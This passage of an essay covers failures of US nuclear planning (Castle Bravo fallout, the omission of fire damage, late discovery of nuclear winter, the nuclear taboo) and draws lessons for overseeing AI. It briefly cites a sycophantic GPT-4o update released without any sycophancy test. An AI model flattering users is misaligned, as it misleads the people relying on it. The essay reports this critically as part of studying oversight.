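The harm to the fishermen had more to do with organisation. They were 14 miles outside the official danger area, but the US Navy had drawn its boundary to stop enemy nations from gathering information, not to protect anyone's health. The military later made the area ten times larger. The choice of site also mattered, because Bravo went off on a coral reef. A 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded in 1961 produced far less fallout because its fireball never touched the ground. Imagination might have helped a little, since someone who had pictured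 a boat just beyond the boundary might have asked what the boundary was for.

### Why US planners left out fire

The omission of fire is more revealing because the planners had decades to correct it. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden of Stanford University asked why the US military learned to predict blast damage in detail but left fire out of its estimates. The planners must have known that fires had burned down Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima during the war.

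*It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) describes Eden's scenario of a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon. The bomb would start a fire covering 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would destroy. Eden estimates that fire doubles the damage from modern nuclear weapons, and considers this estimate very conservative.

Fire also becomes more important as bombs get bigger. As a rough rule that ignores haze and terrain, the distance at which heat starts fires grows with the square root of a bomb's power, while the distance at which blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root. A 300-kiloton bomb is about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so it would burn about 20 times as much area but flatten only about 7 times as much. Leaving out fire therefore caused a much smaller error for the first atomic bombs than for the weapons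 that replaced them.

Several people in the government saw the problem early. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, wrote that a 5-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out, and they briefed officials up to President Truman. When the military drew up its first unified nuclear war plan in 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates objected that it considered only blast damage. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote that there would certainly be many firestorms. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, made the same criticism to President Eisenhower, who said the briefing had badly frightened him.

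Eisenhower had imagined enough to be frightened, but the nuclear war plan did not change. In 1961 the planning staff told the critics that firestorms "may or may not occur".

Eden explains this by what she calls an organisational frame, which is an organisation's settled view of which problems count and what a solution should look like. The organisation collects knowledge about those problems and neglects others. The Air Force had focused first on blast, and by the early 1950s its analysts had a numerical system that predicted blast damage quite accurately. For a famous test in March 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better. According to a letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*, some of the people who wrote the official surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been annoyed because fire damage made blast damage harder to assess.

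The planners considered fire damage unpredictable partly because they had spent years learning to predict blast damage instead. In the 1980s, the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues used government funding to develop a way to include fire in damage predictions. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled the research in the early 1990s. "To my mind, fire is gravy", he said, meaning that it would only add to damage he already considered sufficient.

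### Were the planners hiding from the horror?

Anders might say that the planners ignored fire because they could not bear to think about it. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, finds a similar explanation persuasive and suggests that officials may also have feared the public's moral repugnance. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, replies that she considered both possibilities and found that "neither horror nor moral repugnance was salient". The military showed no particular sensitivity about fire and no fear that its calculations would become public. She also saw no evidence that a lack of imagination explained the 1992 decision not to reconsider fire damage. She allows that research on senior Air Force officers might reveal more moral concern than she found at lower levels.

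The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), reviewing the book in *Whole World on Fire*, prefers a simpler explanation, ordinary government inertia, to the conspiracy he thinks Eden sees. He points out that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires before the 1980s. Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, answers that he got her main scenario wrong, including the size of the bomb and the height at which it exploded. His point about the missing methods is fair, but it doesn't explain why they were missing. Predicting blast had also required years of tests and analysis, and the government had paid for them.

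Inertia may not be the full explanation either, because some gaps in an organisation's knowledge are deliberate. In 1957 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that a Pentagon study had found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all of a bomb's effects. According to him, the Pentagon suppressed the study and destroyed every copy. The Air Force benefited from estimates that made more and larger weapons seem necessary. Burke had his own interest in criticising those estimates, because he saw the new planning staff as an Air Force attempt to gain power.

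Colley's doubts about predicting fire had some basis, since even today's models don't predict fires in cities well. But leaving fire out meant treating its effect as zero, which everyone knew was wrong. OpenAI's approval of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, since no launch test measured sycophancy.

Eden's later work fits Anders's argument better. *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Eden, 2020) quotes an official who worked on the war plans near the end of the Cold War. The official at first found the plans overwhelming and wanted to shake the planners, but said that anyone who did the job for long had to "stop thinking about what executing one of those options really means".

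Eden describes five things that make this possible. Planners believe that their plans prevent war, and they don't intend to kill civilians. Dissent can end a military career. Dark jokes give planners some distance from the work, which consists of narrow mathematical tasks. For example, a planner may have to find a way to destroy 90 of every 100 factories of a certain type. If a simulation shows that the plan would destroy only 70, the planner adds or moves warheads. The calculation leaves out the people in and around the factories. At one briefing, someone asked how many people the plan would kill. The officer replied that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and carried on.

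These planners closely resemble Anders' coagents. But the official could feel the horror on arrival and lost that feeling on the job, which fits better with Schwarz's idea of a capacity that atrophies than with a fixed human limit. This suggests that an organisation could counter the loss by asking newcomers what shocks them and writing down their answers before they get used to the work.

### Nuclear winter

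The third failure took even longer to discover. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, a 1985 history, describes studies of fallout in the 1950s, dust in the 1960s and damage to the ozone layer in the 1970s. In 1975 a panel judged that dust from a 10,000-megaton war would probably cool the climate no more than the eruption of Krakatau did in 1883. None of these studies considered what smoke from burning cities and forests would do.

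Two unrelated lines of research changed this. In 1980, scientists proposed that dust from an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by blocking out the sun, which prompted new questions about dust from nuclear explosions. The chemist Paul Crutzen had been sampling smoke from forest fires in Brazil. According to the American Institute of Physics, he read the 1975 report and worried that it had concentrated on dust. In 1982 he and John Birks published the first calculations of how much sunlight the smoke from a nuclear war might block. A year later, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and their colleagues estimated that a 5,000-megaton war could cause what they called a "nuclear winter", lowering land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere to about −23°C.

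The planners and scientists hadn't thought of the effect, so this comes closest to a failure of imagination, though of the kind that concerned Wiener. They needed someone who knew about smoke, and more effort to picture the victims might not have helped. The organisations involved didn't make it easy for such a person to come along. They treated fire as secondary, and RAND's 1966 study of the environmental effects of nuclear war was classified, as *Nuclear Winter Theory* notes.

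Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. The US Congress asked for a new assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The report reviews existing research and adds no new modelling. It follows a chain of effects from the explosions to fires, smoke, climate, harvests and societies, and stresses that uncertainty builds up at every step.

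The main disagreement is over how much soot a nuclear war would send into the upper atmosphere, as two studies described by the National Academies show. In 2007, researchers assumed that a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would send up 5 million tonnes, and calculated that the world would cool by about 1.25°C. In 2018, a team with members from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, simulated the fires in a comparable war. Only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, and the effect on temperature was not statistically significant. When the same team assumed 5 million tonnes, it found cooling of up to 2°C, so the two groups roughly agree on the effect of a given amount of soot. The amount that would rise depends on how cities burn, which war planners had decided not to study.

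The disagreement is also political. Ross (2025) observes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists have generally predicted severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have criticised those predictions. Ross clearly sympathises with the university scientists, but his evidence about who benefits from which answer doesn't settle how much soot would rise. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

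### Restraint since 1945

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since August 1945. If people felt less restraint as their power grew, one would expect them to have used these weapons again. Leaders have considered it. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and President Kennedy's advisers gave him a plan for the 1961 Berlin crisis whose last stage was general nuclear war.

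Fear of retaliation explains some of this restraint. But the United States also did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, where its enemies had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in 1999 that deterrence alone could not explain non-use. The Economist's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* summarises her view that it also depended on a growing sense that these weapons were wrong in themselves. She called this the nuclear taboo, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* quotes her definition of a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition".

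Like the rule that switches off the benefits agent, a taboo removes an option before anyone weighs the consequences, so a leader doesn't have to picture 100,000 deaths before every decision. Tannenwald gives protest movements and countries without nuclear weapons much of the credit for creating the taboo, so Anders and the people who marched with him in Japan may have contributed to a restraint that he hardly believed possible.

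The ban on nuclear tests is also evidence against fatalism. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* credits the public outcry over Castle Bravo with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a pause in testing within two months of the accident, and the treaty took nine years. It did not limit the arsenals, and both superpowers went on testing underground. People had learned about a harm and acted on it, but mainly on the fallout that was contaminating their own food.

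Learning about nuclear winter may also have helped. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) quotes Mikhail Gorbachev, who called the knowledge "a great stimulus to us" to act. In a 1985 interview, President Reagan compared nuclear winter to the snow that fell in July after a volcanic eruption in the 1800s. Robock and several of his colleagues did much of the research on nuclear winter, so they have an interest in its importance. They suggest that awareness of it explains why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but this can't account for the first 38 years, when nobody had heard of it. Still, both leaders took seriously an effect that no one had experienced.

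The taboo could also weaken. Tannenwald's *The Great Unraveling* describes a new era of more nuclear powers and new arms races. E-International Relations' *From Hiroshima to Ukraine* (2025) points to Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. Hoekema's *Strengthen the Nuclear Taboo* (2026) describes a growing feeling that nuclear weapons are "normal" weapons. The Iran survey suggests many Americans would accept a nuclear strike if it saved enough of their own soldiers.

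### How much was luck?

A taboo restrains people who are deciding whether to attack, but it does little about accidents and false alarms. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board. A government engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Human oversight of an automated system worked in this case, and it depended on Petrov's knowledge and doubt more than on a vivid picture of the victims. It also depended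 on who was on duty. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to follow orders, and that it was lucky he was on shift that night.

The record of non-use can't show that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% each year since 1945, the world would have had about a 44% chance of going 81 years without it, or about 19% if the yearly risk had been 2%. Only a yearly risk above roughly 3.6% would make the actual outcome very surprising, with a probability below 1 in 20. So the record supports the claim that leaders can hold back, but it is much weaker evidence that their weapons were under safe control.

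### Does vivid imagery change what people do?

Anders wanted people to stretch their imagination through exercises. The closest thing to a mass exercise was *The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983. It showed ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear war, and about 100 million Americans watched it. William Adams and his colleagues at George Washington University surveyed people shortly before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions about nuclear policy. Perhaps most viewers already believed that nuclear war would be terrible, and the film didn't show which policy would prevent it.

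Reagan had seen the film at Camp David in October. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Supporters of more weapons and supporters of disarmament could both have agreed with that. Reagan adopted a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union in January 1984, but by then he had also received a briefing on the real war plan and learned of Soviet fears about a NATO exercise. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, so the film probably strengthened a conviction he already held.

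Some experimental evidence supports the remedy. Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes the political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose surveys found that Americans became less willing to support nuclear strikes when researchers told them about international law or reminded them of the weapons' inhumane effects. This suggests that vividness can change attitudes, at least briefly.

Public concern about a disaster can fade quickly, as the reaction to the photograph of Alan Kurdi shows. Alan was a young Syrian boy who drowned in September 2015 while his family was trying to reach Greece, and newspapers around the world printed a picture of his body on a Turkish beach. In 2017, Paul Slovic and his colleagues reported that a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees received about 100 times as many donations a day in the week after the picture appeared as in the week before. Within about six weeks, donations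 had fallen back to roughly their old level, although the war continued.

But the number of people signing up to give monthly also rose about tenfold, and very few cancelled over the following months. The feeling presumably faded for these donors too, but they had already arranged the payments. While people still care about a shocking incident, an organisation that oversees AI could likewise adopt a permanent test or a rule for stopping the system. The incident may be unusual, though, and the rule could address the wrong danger.

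Anders lost confidence in his remedy. Van Munster and Sylvest report that by the mid-1980s he thought most people were quite happy to live without imagining the consequences of what they did. He then considered violence against those in command of nuclear weapons, which van Munster and Sylvest call a severe intellectual, moral and political failure.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Leaders rarely have to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and when they do, they may have days and a large staff. Someone who supervises a coding agent may face hundreds of requests in a session. A leader could conceivably go through an exercise in moral imagination before deciding, but a supervisor can't realistically do that before every request. The nuclear record is therefore more relevant to people who approve the release of a major AI system than to people who click through permission prompts.

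The taboo also depends on a clear line. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries could refrain from using nuclear weapons, even very small ones, because everyone can tell the difference between using one and using none. No such line separates acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI in general, although people can draw lines for specific uses. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

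Physicists also understand an exploding bomb much better than anyone understands how a large AI model will behave in a new setting. Even the Castle Bravo prediction was wrong by only a factor of 2.5, and the error was obvious at once. The gap in understanding shrinks further along the chain of effects, where people lose their harvests or flee their homes. The National Academies' committee found that human behaviour makes these effects of nuclear war very hard to predict, and the same is true of AI. AI developers have an advantage here, because they can run a system many times and release it in stages, while nobody can try out a small part of a nuclear war to see how the survivors cope.

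Unlike a bomb, an AI system might help people predict what it will do. An overseer could ask it which effects a safety report leaves out, and it has no military career to protect, as a junior officer does. It might still overlook the same effects as its developer, particularly if it has learned from the developer's documents and ratings. A good answer is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In 1960 the defense secretary, the head of the Navy and the president's science adviser told the war planners that they had left out fires, but the planners still did not include them.
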